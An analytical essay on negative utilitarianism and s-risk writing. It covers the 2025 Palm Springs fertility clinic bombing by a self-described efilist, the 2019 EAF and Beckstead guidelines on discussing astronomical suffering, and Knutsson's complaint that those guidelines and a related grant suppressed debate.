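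Critics of negative utilitarianism have done much to spread the idea that it requires destroying the world. Smart imagined a painless weapon, but Ord writes that a thoroughgoing negative utilitarian would support destruction "even by violent means". Knutsson complains that such phrases make the negative utilitarian look like a dangerous fanatic. They could also mislead a reader who already believes that only suffering matters. That reader would learn what the theory supposedly requires but not why its supporters oppose any attempt to destroy the world. This is an ideological hazard, like Bostrom's example of Bob's scripture, and more information is probably the best remedy. Retitling Knutsson's paper, as was attempted, would not have removed an argument that had been in print for sixty years. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh warn that the idea of hastening extinction "might also be dangerous", and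 they responded by publishing their objections to it.

Some readers may not accept the replies even after they are published. A lone reader can't destroy humanity, as Smart's ruler does, but can injure or kill a few people, as the bomber of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs did in 2025. Such an attack adds to the world's suffering and prevents almost none, so even the strictest negative utilitarian should condemn it.

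## The 2025 bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs

On 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus, a 25-year-old Californian, set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, killing himself and injuring four other people. He thought all life should end because it involves so much suffering. Many s-risk writers worry that someone will turn to violence in the belief that it will reduce suffering, and this attack is probably the closest known example. Bartkus called himself a negative utilitarian, but no official statement or news report seems to connect him with writing about s-risks.

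### The attack and the second suspect

The bomb destroyed the building of American Reproductive Centers, which offers in vitro fertilization (IVF) and egg freezing. It damaged no embryos, because the clinic stores them elsewhere, according to The Intercept's *What is “Efilism,” the Obscure Anti-Natalist Ideology of the Palm Springs Bomber?* (2025). The FBI did not know of the bomber before the attack, according to Michigan Public's *What we know about the Palm Springs fertility clinic bombing* (2025). A year later, the clinic was still months away from returning to its rebuilt premises. Its owner forgave the bomber almost immediately, according to Rosen's *Palm Springs IVF Clinic Owner Reflects on Forgiveness* (2026).

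In June 2025 federal agents arrested Daniel Park, a 32-year-old from Washington state. Newsday reported that he had met the bomber in fringe online forums. In the Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges*, prosecutors allege that Park shared the bomber's extremist views, supplied him with materials and stayed at his house for two weeks early in the year. They charged Park with providing material support to terrorists, which carries up to 15 years in prison. Roberts (2025) reports in *Alleged Accomplice of Palm Springs Fertility Clinic Bomber Died by Suicide* that Park died in custody on 24 June and that the county medical examiner found he had killed himself. Both men are dead, so no court will test the allegations or hear evidence about what either believed.

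### Antinatalism, pro-mortalism and efilism

The bomber left a website and a half-hour recording explaining his beliefs. He used three overlapping terms that journalists often confused with suffering-focused ethics.

| View | Main claim | What follows for people already alive |
|---|---|---|
| Antinatalism | It is wrong to bring new people into existence | They should not have children |
| Pro-mortalism | It is better to die sooner than later | Definitions differ on whether this must be voluntary |
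| Efilism | It would be good if all sentient life ended | Their extinction is desirable, along with that of animals |
| Suffering-focused ethics | Preventing suffering has special priority | They should give more weight to preventing suffering |
| Concern about s-risks | The future might contain astronomical suffering | They should try to make such futures less likely |

The South African philosopher David Benatar, the best-known antinatalist, argues that people who never exist can't miss the good things in life, whereas anyone who does exist suffers serious harms. His argument is about people who don't exist yet, so it doesn't imply that anybody should be killed. Someone who is already alive can lose the good things ahead of them by dying. Antinatalism is also distinct from suffering-focused views. A person might oppose having children only because children can't consent to being born, and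 a person who prioritizes preventing suffering might still have children, expecting them to live good lives or help others.

Pro-mortalism is harder to define. Pozzoli (2025), in *Murder of the Universe?*, describes it as the view that it is desirable to stop existing, which may allow or encourage suicide but opposes harming others. Baumgartner (2025), in *Killing for Nothing*, also applies the term to people who think it better for sentient beings to die sooner, even if those beings don't choose to. The bomber called himself a pro-mortalist, but on Pozzoli's definition he wasn't one, since he injured four people. Pozzoli classifies him as an efilist who used the two words interchangeably.

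"Efilism" comes from "life" spelled backwards. The idea appeared online in the late 2000s, and Baumgartner reports that a YouTuber known as Inmendham supposedly coined the word. Efilists extend antinatalism from humans to every creature that can feel. Some consider ending all sentient life a duty, a conclusion that Smart presented as an objection to negative utilitarianism.

Suffering-focused ethics is much broader than efilism and is compatible with a strict duty not to kill. According to Knutsson and Vinding, its main concern is usually severe suffering rather than discomfort. Concern about s-risks is even further from efilism. An efilist thinks ordinary life on Earth is already bad enough to end, while an s-risk researcher worries about futures far worse than the present and may want humanity to survive so that somebody can prevent them.

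The Department of Justice blurred some of these distinctions by attributing the attack to "pro-mortalism, anti-natalism, and anti-pro-life ideology" and defining all three together as the belief that people should not be born without their consent and that non-existence is best. The term "anti-pro-life" also suggests a dispute about abortion, which the clinic did not offer.

### How close he was to suffering-focused writing

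The strongest link between the bomber and negative utilitarianism is his own description of himself. According to an essay in the magazine Public Seminar (2025), he wrote on his website about a friend who had died and called the two of them "negative utilitarians". He evidently knew the term and thought it fitted him, but nobody has reported where he learned it. He could easily have picked it up in a forum without reading any philosophy.

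The sources he recommended to readers suggest that he got most of his ideas online. According to The Intercept, he directed people to Inmendham's videos, a Reddit group about efilism, and writings by the man who attacked Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012. The Intercept contrasts these sources with Benatar's academic work.

Some commentators linked the bombing to philosophy. Five days after it, a column in PJ Media (2025), a conservative website, quoted a passage about the "benevolent world-exploder" and remarked that nobody had banned this dangerous idea. The column shows that a hostile reader could connect the thought experiment with the crime, but it is not evidence that the bomber had heard of the thought experiment.

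Public Seminar compares the bomber with the Zizians, a group that once had ties to the rationalist and effective altruist communities. Members allegedly murdered a landlord who was testifying against them, and a US border patrol officer died in a confrontation with the group in January 2025. The Zizians' concerns were closer to s-risks than the bomber's were. They wanted to protect all sentient life from AI, and their leader, Ziz LaSota, wrote that she did not trust humans to create a universe with more good than bad. But Public Seminar reports no contact between the group and the bomber, and neither death appears to have resulted from a plan to prevent suffering by ending life.

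### How antinatalists and others responded

The day after the bombing, Inmendham posted a video denouncing it. He blamed lonely and despondent people who have little invested in their own lives. He may be partly right, but he had an obvious interest in blaming something other than efilism. Pozzoli found that several prominent efilists had justified violence, played it down or directly advocated it, so Inmendham's denunciation doesn't show that efilists in general reject violence.

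Reddit closed its efilism group, which had over 12,000 members, within hours of the attack, according to The Independent. The group had rules against violent speech, although Pozzoli suspects that its moderators adopted them partly to avoid trouble with Reddit. The closure presumably made it harder for newcomers to find efilist material. It also removed a place where members could have argued against the attack and researchers could have seen how many did.

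Organizations that work on suffering-focused ethics do not seem to have commented, though a short statement could easily have escaped notice. They may have been reluctant to associate themselves with a crime in which they had no part. If they did stay silent, their silence left others to explain the philosophy, sometimes badly. Futurism traced pro-mortalism to negative utilitarianism, which it described as limiting human suffering "while maximizing pleasure". That is closer to traditional utilitarianism, which negative utilitarians reject.

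### What ideology explains

The bomber's ideology clearly helps explain his choice of target. He said he chose a fertility clinic because it symbolized the creation of new life, and it is hard to see why someone without his beliefs would have picked one. It is less clear that his ideology explains why he decided to die or to hurt anyone.

The bomber's close friend had died about a month earlier, and prosecutors in Washington state said that she might have persuaded her boyfriend to kill her. The Long Beach Post reported that she and the bomber may have had a suicide pact. He wrote that he had borderline personality disorder, which can involve unstable relationships and impulsive behaviour. Public Seminar concludes that his friend's death spurred him to act, but that he also acted out of conviction.

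These explanations are difficult to separate. Someone who already wants to die may be drawn to a philosophy that approves of it, and the philosophy may then make suicide seem principled and remove a reason to seek help. The bomber's friend shared his beliefs, so when she died he lost both a friend and the one person he believed understood them. We can't tell from one case whether he would have attacked anyone if he had never heard of efilism.

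The bomber also took much of the form of his attack from earlier attackers who did not share his aims. Pozzoli notes that the bomber's website used a question-and-answer format, like that of the man who attacked two mosques in Christchurch in 2019, and that he tried to livestream the bombing, as previous attackers had. The Christchurch attacker had an entirely different ideology. The bomber presented the Sandy Hook attacker as a predecessor, relying on transcripts of videos that man had allegedly made. Even if the transcripts are genuine, their author said he differed from the efilists in several respects.

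Researchers have described similar patterns in other attacks. An analysis in CTC Sentinel (2026), a terrorism journal published at the US military academy at West Point, describes school violence as a "mimetic chain", in which attackers copy those before them. In *Nihilistic and Apocalyptic Violent Extremism*, Peden argues that mixed, unclear and unstable beliefs often drive recent attacks, and that attackers increasingly seek a symbolic spectacle instead of a strategic result. Peden's second point fits this case better than the first, because the bomber's beliefs were fairly definite, but the attack achieved almost nothing by the standards of those beliefs except publicity, which he had said he wanted.

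Baumgartner gives ideology a larger role. He calls the attack "the logical endpoint" of a movement that glorifies the end of all sentient life, and rejects the idea that it was just an aberration of madness. His view has some support, since efilists do regard extinction as desirable and some defend violence. But bombing one clinic doesn't follow logically from wanting all life to end, and an efilist could consistently condemn the attack, as Inmendham did.

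None of this research measures how much ideology contributes to lone attacks. To do that, researchers would have to compare attackers with people who held the same beliefs and had similar troubles but never became violent. Case studies usually begin with an attacker, so they can show what he believed and whom he copied, but not how often those beliefs lead to violence.

### How US authorities classify such attacks

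Officials called the bombing domestic terrorism, and the FBI said the bomber had "nihilistic ideations". Since 2025, US authorities have also used the category "nihilistic violent extremism". Court documents apply it to 764, an online network that exploits children and, according to the FBI, aims to destroy civilized society. Baumgartner discusses the bombing alongside 764 and two school shootings whose perpetrators combined racial hatred with despair and admiration for earlier killers.

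The label describes the bomber's imitation of other attackers better than it describes his beliefs. The extremism researcher Marc-André Argentino, cited by Baumgartner, explains that nihilism denies objective morality, whereas efilism claims that people have a moral duty to eliminate suffering. If officials trying to prevent attacks assume that such a person believes in nothing, they may overlook the moral argument that persuaded him and miss the chance to answer it.

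The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, reported in March 2026 that US attacks and plots in 2025 showed unclear motives and a rise in nihilistic violence. Two of its analysts had warned in July 2025 that officials and researchers might apply the "nihilistic" label too widely, which could make the problem worse. A rise in such a broad category is weak evidence that efilist violence is becoming more common.

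### What a single attack can show

Pozzoli wrote in June 2025 that efilism had no previous link to ideological violence. Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions* reports that the FBI had apparently never before used the word "antinatalist" in an official crime report. The Sandy Hook attack is a doubtful precedent because the evidence linking it to efilism comes from the disputed transcripts. ASRM, a professional body for fertility doctors, said police saw no sign that the bombing was part of a broader coordinated movement.

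The attack shows that a person can want to end life to prevent suffering and also be willing to injure strangers. Before 2025, someone could reasonably have said that this danger existed only in thought experiments. There is no evidence that the bomber had read any academic literature on negative utilitarianism, so the attack does not show that published philosophy caused the violence.

One attacker for every 12,000 members of Reddit's efilism group is a high rate of suicide bombing. At that rate, the US population would produce about 28,000 suicide bombers. But this isn't evidence that efilism is especially dangerous, because a rate based on one case is extremely uncertain and the group may have attracted people who were already suicidal. We also don't know how many members accepted efilism.

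The evidence against the forums is stronger than the evidence against academic philosophy. Without the forums, the bomber and Park would probably never have met, and if the charges against Park were accurate, Park gave the bomber practical help as well as company. Withholding a paper on negative utilitarianism would not have prevented their meeting.

Suppressing discussion of efilism might not have prevented the bombing either. The bomber complained at length that social media companies were censoring efilism, and Pozzoli argues that he attacked partly to get it the attention he thought they had denied it. This doesn't show that moderation caused the bombing, since a person determined to spread an idea can treat any lack of interest as censorship.

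More discussion might not have changed his mind. In his recording, he raised and dismissed objections to efilism, and he called those who disagreed stupid or dishonest. Most of the objections he is known to have answered came from people who think life is worth living. It is unclear whether he ever encountered the arguments against violence made by people who shared his concern about suffering. Those arguments would have had a better chance of persuading him, because he could have accepted them without deciding that life is good.

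## The 2019 guidelines on writing about astronomical suffering

Six years before the Palm Springs bombing, staff at the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) and its research institute, FRI, feared that a reader might turn to violence to prevent suffering. *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes* (Vollmer, Torges and colleagues, 2019) advised people who want to reduce suffering in the long-term future on how to write about it. *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* (Beckstead, 2019) responded with matching advice for people who mainly want to prevent human extinction. The two sides agreed, in effect, to write with each other's concerns in mind. EAF and its successor, CLR, repeatedly planned to assess the results but do not seem to have published an assessment.

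### Three beliefs that are dangerous together

Vollmer and colleagues argue that people are particularly likely to do harm if they hold three beliefs at once:

1. Negative future. Civilization is on a course that will probably produce more disvalue than value ("disvalue" means anything bad, such as suffering).
2. Naive consequentialist unilateralism. You should always do whatever has the best expected results by your own calculation, even if it breaks common-sense rules and most other people object.
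3. Taking ideas seriously. You should take your explicit beliefs and goals literally and look for creative, unconventional ways to act on them.

They abbreviate the combination to NNT. Someone who holds only the first belief may simply be gloomy, and someone who holds the first and third may give half their salary to s-risk research. The second belief removes the usual restraints. A person who holds all three might decide that civilization has to end and that nobody else needs to agree. Vollmer and colleagues add that the combination doesn't always lead to harm, since that also depends on the person's other beliefs.

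Weakening any one of the beliefs would break up the combination. EAF already discouraged the second in its writing, but some readers would adopt it anyway. It didn't want to discourage the third in general, because it considers taking ideas seriously a core part of effective altruism. EAF was partly responsible for the first, since people who read its work on terrible futures might come to expect one. It therefore decided to advocate the first belief less and keep discouraging the second.

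Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people read about s-risks, and that 30% come to hold the first belief, 5% the second and 20% the third. If the beliefs are independent, 30 readers hold all three. Halving the number who hold the first belief would reduce this to 15, and so would halving the number who hold the second. But halving the first group means keeping 1,500 people from a conclusion that almost all of them would have held harmlessly, while halving the second means changing only 250 people's minds. Arguing against acting alone is therefore the better-targeted precaution if it works. Its disadvantage is that an author can't make readers cautious, but can easily leave pessimism out of an essay.

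The first belief also depends partly on ethics. Vollmer and colleagues report that most researchers who focus on reducing suffering expect, on empirical grounds, that the long-term future will be very positive. But someone who gives suffering enough extra weight can expect a mostly happy future and still think it will contain more disvalue than value. A reader can therefore reach the first belief through ethics alone, so an author who wants to avoid spreading it has to be careful with moral arguments as well as forecasts. Vollmer and colleagues take no position on whether promoting one's moral views is uncooperative in general. They say their main concern is harmful action by people who hold all three beliefs.

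The guidelines give both moral and practical reasons for caution. Violence would wrong other people, and an attempt to cause extinction would very likely fail or backfire and might well increase suffering. It would also ruin the field's reputation. AI alignment researchers would stop working with people they distrusted, and donors and talented recruits would stay away. Careful writing could bring joint research retreats, advice from senior researchers and better access to large donors. These benefits have little to do with anyone's safety, and a reader could fairly ask how much they influenced the advice. Vollmer and colleagues state them openly, and think many of the recommendations would be worth following even if the other side did nothing in return.

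### What the four recommendations ask of an author

The guidelines cover all public communication, including scholarly papers, talks, personal blogs and social media.

The first recommendation is to minimize the chance that readers will contemplate causing extinction. Before publishing anything on s-risks or suffering-focused ethics, authors should ask whether anyone could conclude from it that extinction might be a good idea, or that it might be right to disrupt efforts to prevent it. They should also consider that other people may pass on a cruder version. Vollmer and colleagues consider a text particularly risky if it presents raising the risk of extinction as praiseworthy, draws attention to the option of destroying the world, or suggests methods. Their document links to Knutsson's paper on the world destruction argument, apparently as an example. If such ideas are central to a text,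 the author should reconsider publishing it. If a reader might merely infer them, the author should look for ways to make that less likely.

As an alternative, Vollmer and colleagues recommend writing about practical ways to reduce s-risks without mentioning how the future could be bad overall. They expect this to do about as much good, because many articles on the theoretical questions already exist. Authors can also send sensitive drafts to other researchers as Google Docs or PDF files without publishing them online, which is how EAF had raised awareness of s-risks. Private sharing is sensible for a rough draft, but if a document stays private permanently, newcomers don't receive it and outsiders can't correct it. The existing public articles will also become outdated if researchers make their corrections only in private.

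The scope of the first recommendation is unclear. After the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) announced the guidelines, a commenter asked whether an author could still argue publicly against working on extinction risks, or in favour of voluntary human extinction. EAF answered that arguing against work on extinction risks "seems fine", but that arguing for voluntary extinction might inspire riskier content, depending on the framing and context. An author may therefore say that other problems deserve the money more. This is a substantial freedom, because a successful argument of that kind could also leave humanity less protected.

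The second recommendation is that authors who still want to discuss the fundamental questions be balanced. They should go "beyond academic norms" by including some of the best arguments against their position and, if appropriate, mentioning that many effective altruists accept those arguments. Vollmer and colleagues suggest papers on why nonexistence might be bad, on reasons to expect a good future, and on how to act when unsure which moral theory is right. When writing about present-day suffering, authors may do better to appeal to the fact that everyone thinks suffering is bad than to explicitly defend a suffering-focused view.

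Good opposing arguments help readers think. The popularity of those arguments among effective altruists is less informative, because people in a small movement read the same essays and influence one another. But it may still be useful, because learning that many thoughtful people disagree gives readers a reason not to act alone, even if they find the arguments unconvincing.

Third, authors should promote cooperation and compromise. They can refer to work on the unilateralist's curse or on moral trade, in which people with different values each do something that the other cares about. They can also acknowledge that preventing extinction and helping civilization to flourish are other good ways to improve the long-term future. Of the four recommendations, this one probably achieves the most for the effort it takes. It directly counters the second belief, takes a paragraph or two to follow, and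 doesn't require leaving anything out.

The fourth recommendation concerns vivid descriptions of suffering and dystopian futures. Vollmer and colleagues fear that such descriptions may provoke rash, emotional decisions and make particular outcomes seem more likely than they are. They accept that a graphic description can show how bad an experience is, but would use one only where it is essential to the point, and with context and caveats. The advice might also spare some readers distress, though they don't mention that as a reason.

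A checklist at the end summarizes the advice. Before writing, authors should consider whether a new text would add enough to existing work to justify the risk. They might also try adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree write together. Before publishing, they should consider asking people with different views for comments. Vollmer and his co-author, Lukas Gloor, also offer to read drafts, though someone who helped write the guidelines is less likely to notice when the advice is bad.

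### The least sophisticated reader

Another item on the checklist is to "model your least sophisticated reader" by considering whether this person could come away believing that the future is more negative than the author thinks it is, or that raising the risk of extinction might be right.

An author who fails the first half of the test has exaggerated or written unclearly, and should fix that anyway. The second half is much harder to pass. If one reader in 10,000 would draw a violent conclusion from even the most careful essay, about five of 50,000 readers would do so. Taken literally, the test would rule out almost any popular text on the subject, and it would become stricter as the audience grew. Vollmer and colleagues say that the spirit of the guidelines matters more than the letter, so under a more reasonable version, authors would consider how many additional readers a passage is likely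 to mislead and what readers would miss without it.

Cutting the passage is not always the answer, because the first recommendation can work against the third. An author who removes the whole subject to protect the least sophisticated reader also removes any paragraph on why attempts to cause extinction would increase suffering. A reader who already believes that the future will be terrible might learn a great deal from that paragraph, but learns nothing new from a grim sentence.

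### A bleak sentence rewritten

Suppose that an author has written this sentence:

> If humanity colonizes space, the future will contain more misery than joy, with trillions of digital minds screaming for help that never comes.

It doesn't mention extinction, but a reader could easily infer that it would be better if humanity never got that far. Under the guidelines, the author might write this instead:

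> Some future societies may run digital minds that can suffer. Researchers disagree about how likely this is, and many expect the long-term future to be very good. Legal protection for such minds could reduce the risk if it is agreed on before anyone can create them in large numbers. People who disagree about the future as a whole could support this protection.

The second version is better because it gives the reader something to do besides despair, it doesn't present a guess as a certainty, and someone who expects a wonderful future can agree with all of it. It also leaves out the screaming, which didn't help the reader judge how likely the scenario is.

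However, the second version drops the author's main claim, that misery will outweigh joy, which a critic could examine and reject. It says only that some minds may suffer, which hardly anyone would dispute. A reader also can't tell why the author considers this more urgent than preventing a pandemic. If the author believes the original claim, the second version hides a conclusion that motivated the whole essay, even though it contains no lie.

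Vollmer and colleagues write that they don't ask anyone to lie or distort their views. A writer can mention opposing views, and say that they are plausible and widely accepted, without endorsing them. A writer who can't reconcile cooperation with honesty should choose honesty. This clearly forbids pretending to be optimistic. Whether it requires pessimists to say that they are pessimistic is less clear, since the first recommendation is that they not bring up the subject.

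The author could keep the claim by adding a sentence such as "I expect the suffering to outweigh the happiness, partly because I give suffering more weight than most people do." This fits the second recommendation, especially next to the remark that many researchers disagree. However, the first belief stays in the text, which is unavoidable if readers are to know what the author thinks.

### What Beckstead asked of the other side

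Beckstead was then a program officer at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of effective altruism that recommended a $1 million grant to EAF the same year. He wrote the guidelines mainly for organizations that publish on longtermism and existential risk. Five of them endorsed the guidelines: 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Center for Applied Rationality, MIRI and Open Philanthropy. So did Nick Bostrom, the philosophers Will MacAskill and Toby Ord, and the researcher Carl Shulman. Together, these people and organizations wrote much of what newcomers read about the long-term future.

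Beckstead asks authors to acknowledge that the future might go badly even if humanity survives. Societies might pass on the flaws of their present cultures, AI systems might fight one another, or a single world power might follow bad principles. He also asks authors to avoid giving the impression that longtermism is only about preventing extinction, and to consider mentioning other ways to improve the future, such as preventing AI arms races.

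Authors should also state any assumptions that people with suffering-focused views might reject. For example, the usual case for preventing extinction assumes that it is very good for many flourishing generations to exist, and that future lives will on average be worth living. Authors who have never met anyone who doubts these assumptions may not realize they need to state them.

Beckstead asks authors to discuss ideas for preventing astronomical suffering where appropriate. He put this request in bold because it was especially important to EAF, but he attached three conditions: the author should be comfortable discussing such ideas and think that doing so is plausibly helpful, the audience should be open to unusual ideas, and the author should follow EAF's guidelines. He also recommends introductory reading on s-risks and suggests that anyone writing a foundational work on longtermism consider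 asking Vollmer, Gloor or somebody else familiar with s-risks for comments.

The exchange looks like this:

| | Writers focused on suffering | Writers focused on extinction |
|---|---|---|
| What they give | Less public argument that the future will be bad overall, more space for opposing views, fewer graphic descriptions | An acknowledgement that survival could still bring great suffering, clearly stated assumptions, some discussion of how to prevent s-risks |
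| What they hope to get | More attention to s-risks in popular texts, more help from outside experts, better access to funders | Fewer readers who might try to cause extinction or obstruct efforts to prevent it |

One reader objected on the EA Forum that this trade was lopsided, because almost everyone already considers astronomical suffering bad, so extinction-focused writers give up little by mentioning it. That is partly right, but Beckstead also asks them to state their assumptions, which exposes a weak point in their own case. Readers can check more easily whether authors have done what Beckstead asks, because he mostly asks them to add something, while EAF asks some authors to leave something out.

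The same difference affects Beckstead's clause on truth, which tells authors to side with promoting the truth if it conflicts with cooperation. He warns them not to treat ideas as more plausible than they think they are, discuss hypotheses they consider too implausible, cite work that doesn't deserve it, or support proposals they find unpromising. All four warnings protect authors from saying too much on behalf of the other side, but authors following EAF's guidelines are more likely to say too little on their own behalf. EAF's instruction to side with honesty is shorter and has no matching list of warnings. It could, for instance, have told authors not to withhold a conclusion that readers need in order to understand the argument.

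### The rule against violence

The two documents contain nearly identical statements against violence. Both draw a "bright line" at serious violence that almost everyone would recognize as wrong. Anyone who commits or advocates such acts is unwelcome in the effective altruism community, whether or not they believe the act would reduce s-risks, help the poor or protect animals. Both documents describe claims that such violence could be part of the best plan as highly dubious, but the rule doesn't depend on disproving those claims.

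One strength of the rule is that it applies "whatever the merits of these claims". A person who holds the three beliefs might otherwise weigh the claims and find a clever reason why their own case is an exception.

Beckstead gives examples to show what the rule covers. Robbing a bank at gunpoint to donate the money is a clear violation. The rule doesn't cover stealing a laptop for a good cause, which isn't violent, or shoving somebody at a conference, which isn't severe. A harder example is an activist who breaks into a factory farm to rescue hens and badly injures a guard who attacks her. The rule doesn't cover this case either, because people might disagree about her right to defend herself. Beckstead stresses that many of the acts outside the rule are still wrong.

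Both documents strongly encourage people to report anyone who advocates or pursues such violence to named contacts. They also invite reports about anyone who is "seriously considering or seriously discussing" it, though this alone is not a reason to exclude the person. Early reports could save lives, but it is difficult to tell a serious discussion of violence from a philosophical one, especially in a field whose most famous thought experiment involves killing everyone, and neither document explains how to distinguish them. Someone with frightening thoughts may also be less willing to confide in a friend who might report them. EAF's promise of confidentiality to reasonable people who approach it only partly addresses this problem.

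In 2019 Vollmer and colleagues knew of no specific instances of wrongful aggression. The bombing six years later does not test their rule, because the bomber has no known link to the effective altruism community and neither document would have reached him.

### From private documents to an unfinished evaluation

Both documents were private at first, and anyone who wanted to share one had to ask for permission by email. EAF sent its guidelines to the most active authors on its side, while Beckstead worked to get people to read and endorse his. In October 2019 Knutsson publicly criticized people in effective altruism for opaque and one-sided behaviour, and in December EAF made both documents public.

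EAF explained that some community members had asked for transparency and that it agreed with them. It also admitted that it had not asked for feedback on its guidelines systematically enough, which left some people in its network dissatisfied with the result, and that it should have published the full text sooner. The delay was especially unfortunate because the document was about trust, and an author who discovers that colleagues are following unpublished rules may wonder what else they have agreed to.

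The Effective Altruism Foundation expected the guidelines to reduce the risk of violence, attract major funders, bring more outside experts into its research and improve the coverage of s-risks in popular texts. It planned to reassess the costs and benefits at the end of 2020, and said it would adjust the guidelines or, in the worst case, discontinue them.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) postponed the reassessment by a few months, according to its *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*. A year later, CLR reported in its *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021* that it had talked to staff at Open Philanthropy and extended its commitment to the guidelines until at least the end of 2022. It hadn't been able to devote as many resources to the project as it wanted, and planned "a more thorough effort" for 2022.

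No result seems to have followed. The next review from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* (2022), contains nothing about the guidelines or their evaluation, though CLR writes there that it is careful in how it communicates about s-risks and that this limits its outreach. Jesse Clifton, then CLR's executive director, doesn't mention the guidelines in a review of 2023, and neither does Cook (2025) in *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*. They are also absent from CLR's *2025 Plans* and from its latest news, *Summer Update 2026* (2026).

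Staff turnover may be part of the explanation. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page, Vollmer left CLR's staff in 2020, Torges left in 2023, and EAF ceased operations in 2025. The commitment has probably lapsed, since it was last announced to run until "at least" the end of 2022 and CLR doesn't seem to have publicly renewed or withdrawn it. The attitude behind it has survived, as CLR's *About us* page still describes the organization's approach as value pluralism with a strong focus on cooperation. Individual authors may well continue to follow the advice.

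It would be hard to tell whether the guidelines achieved their main purpose, preventing violence. Nobody in EAF knew of any violence before 2019, so a lack of violence among s-risk readers afterwards is only weak evidence that the guidelines worked. Beckstead's half is easier to check, because somebody could count how often the organizations that endorsed it discuss s-risks. For example, 80,000 Hours now has a profile of the problem, but it might have written one anyway.

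Researchers could also test the advice. They could give one group of readers a blunt essay on the future and another group a version that follows the guidelines, then ask both whether causing human extinction might be right. If 2% of the first group and 1% of the second said yes, a study would need about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is many times the number of people who work on s-risks, but it is an ordinary size for an online survey. The same survey could measure how well each group understood the essay's argument, to check whether following the guidelines made it less clear.

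## The complaint that the guidelines suppressed debate

In October 2019, two months before EAF made the guidelines public, Simon Knutsson accused it of helping to suppress a philosophical position. Knutsson was a doctoral student at Stockholm University and a former researcher at EAF's institute FRI. He pointed out that Open Philanthropy had awarded EAF $1 million in the same month that EAF showed him the guidelines. Nick Beckstead, who wrote the companion document, was one of the two people who investigated the grant. Public documents confirm much of what Knutsson described, but they don't show whether the grant depended on the guidelines.

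### What EAF asked of Knutsson

According to Knutsson (2019), Stefan Torges, a co-director of EAF, sent him both documents on 18 July. Torges called them a "coordinated effort", which meant EAF would "promote future pessimism and s-risks to a lesser extent". In exchange, EAF had already been able to comment on important 80,000 Hours articles and on Toby Ord's forthcoming book about existential risk. Beckstead had also invited people to EAF's research retreat in May. Torges expected both sides to gain.

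Vollmer and his co-authors phrased the guidelines as encouragement, but Knutsson understood from Torges that they were binding on anyone EAF employed or funded. He also recalls EAF essentially telling him that he could probably get funding in the future if he followed them. He quotes no message to support either claim. The claim about funding matters more, because Knutsson worked for a university and EAF had no authority over him. An offer of money would have given him a reason to comply regardless of whether the advice was good.

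On 26 July Torges asked whether he could tell "Nick", presumably Beckstead, that Knutsson wasn't comfortable endorsing the guidelines as an academic, "similar to GPI's reservations". GPI is the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford University. Knutsson agreed, though he had other objections too. Vollmer and colleagues name seven organizations that Beckstead hoped to influence with his document. The five that were not part of a university endorsed it. GPI and the Future of Humanity Institute, both at Oxford, did not, so Knutsson was evidently not the only academic with doubts. The Future of Humanity Institute's director, Nick Bostrom, did endorse it personally.

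Three days later he proposed that FRI remove him from its website, which it did.

### Approaches to authors

On 26 July, Torges had also asked Knutsson whether he had considered changing the title or abstract of his paper on the world destruction argument, which a journal had recently accepted, and offered to help. Knutsson refused, and Torges let the matter drop. Someone else suggested a change at about the same stage, and Knutsson didn't find that especially problematic. He objected to Torges's request because EAF had just made an agreement with Beckstead, who he thinks would have liked the paper altered or never published. Knutsson is guessing about Beckstead's wishes, and he offers no evidence that Beckstead knew about the request.

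Torges also contacted a philosophy professor after Knutsson mentioned the professor's seminar, "Pessimism about the Future". The professor planned to argue that it is not unreasonable to think extinction would be good overall. Knutsson doesn't know what Torges said. He would not have minded if Torges had warned the professor to write carefully so that no extremist tried to kill people, but he feared an attempt to silence the professor or change the work.

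In September Jonas Vollmer, EAF's other director, told Knutsson he had talked with someone who was about to ask on the EA Forum how utilitarians feel about thought experiments in which somebody kills everyone and replaces them. Vollmer said he might have discouraged the post if it had used a "world destruction" framing. The post appeared and quoted Knutsson's paper. Vollmer was apparently willing to discourage a phrase, but the argument, which is awkward for traditional utilitarians such as those Knutsson was criticizing, still reached the forum.

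Knutsson's word "censorship" is too strong for the incidents he documents, because nobody at EAF could stop any of these people from publishing. But the requests put more pressure on some authors than on others. Someone whose next grant depends on the organization offering editorial help may find it harder to refuse than a doctoral student with a university salary would.

### Whether the grant depended on the guidelines

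Open Philanthropy wrote on its grant page that it had felt "ambivalent" about EAF's work. It believed that speculative, suffering-focused work could be counterproductive unless people communicated about it carefully. A major purpose of the grant was to encourage EAF and similar grantees to focus more on objectives shared by people with different values. Open Philanthropy was therefore openly paying for a change of emphasis, but it did not mention the guidelines, and few readers would have guessed that the change included writing less about the possibility of a bad future.

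In December 2019, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) said it expected its guidelines to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, and gave Open Philanthropy's grant as an example. Spread over two years, the grant came to $500,000 a year, about half of EAF's planned 2020 budget of $994,000, although part of it was for EAF to make grants of its own.

Knutsson also says he gathered from a conversation with an EAF manager that Open Philanthropy might not have made the grant if EAF had not written the guidelines. This is plausible, but it is his summary of a private conversation, and it fits several arrangements. Open Philanthropy might have made the guidelines a condition of the grant, or hinted that they would help. It might also have worried about EAF's writing, seen that EAF was dealing with the problem, and felt comfortable funding it. A secret condition would have been serious, because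 readers of EAF's work would not have known that a funder had restricted it. The last arrangement would have been fairly ordinary, since funders often trust an applicant more once it has addressed their concerns.

Later events are weak evidence that EAF didn't agree to the guidelines only for the money. In 2021 its successor, the Center on Long-Term Risk, extended its commitment to them until at least the end of 2022, well after the two years covered by the grant. By then it credited its good finances mainly to a different funder, the Center for Emerging Risk Research. However, it made the decision after talking to staff at Open Philanthropy, and may have hoped for more money from that organization.

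### The unanswered questions

In October and November 2019, Knutsson asked Open Philanthropy whether Beckstead had influenced EAF's text and, if so, whether he did it as part of his job. He also asked whether anyone had told EAF that a grant would be more likely or larger if it wrote guidelines. According to Knutsson, a communications officer replied twice that Open Philanthropy had nothing to add to the grant page.

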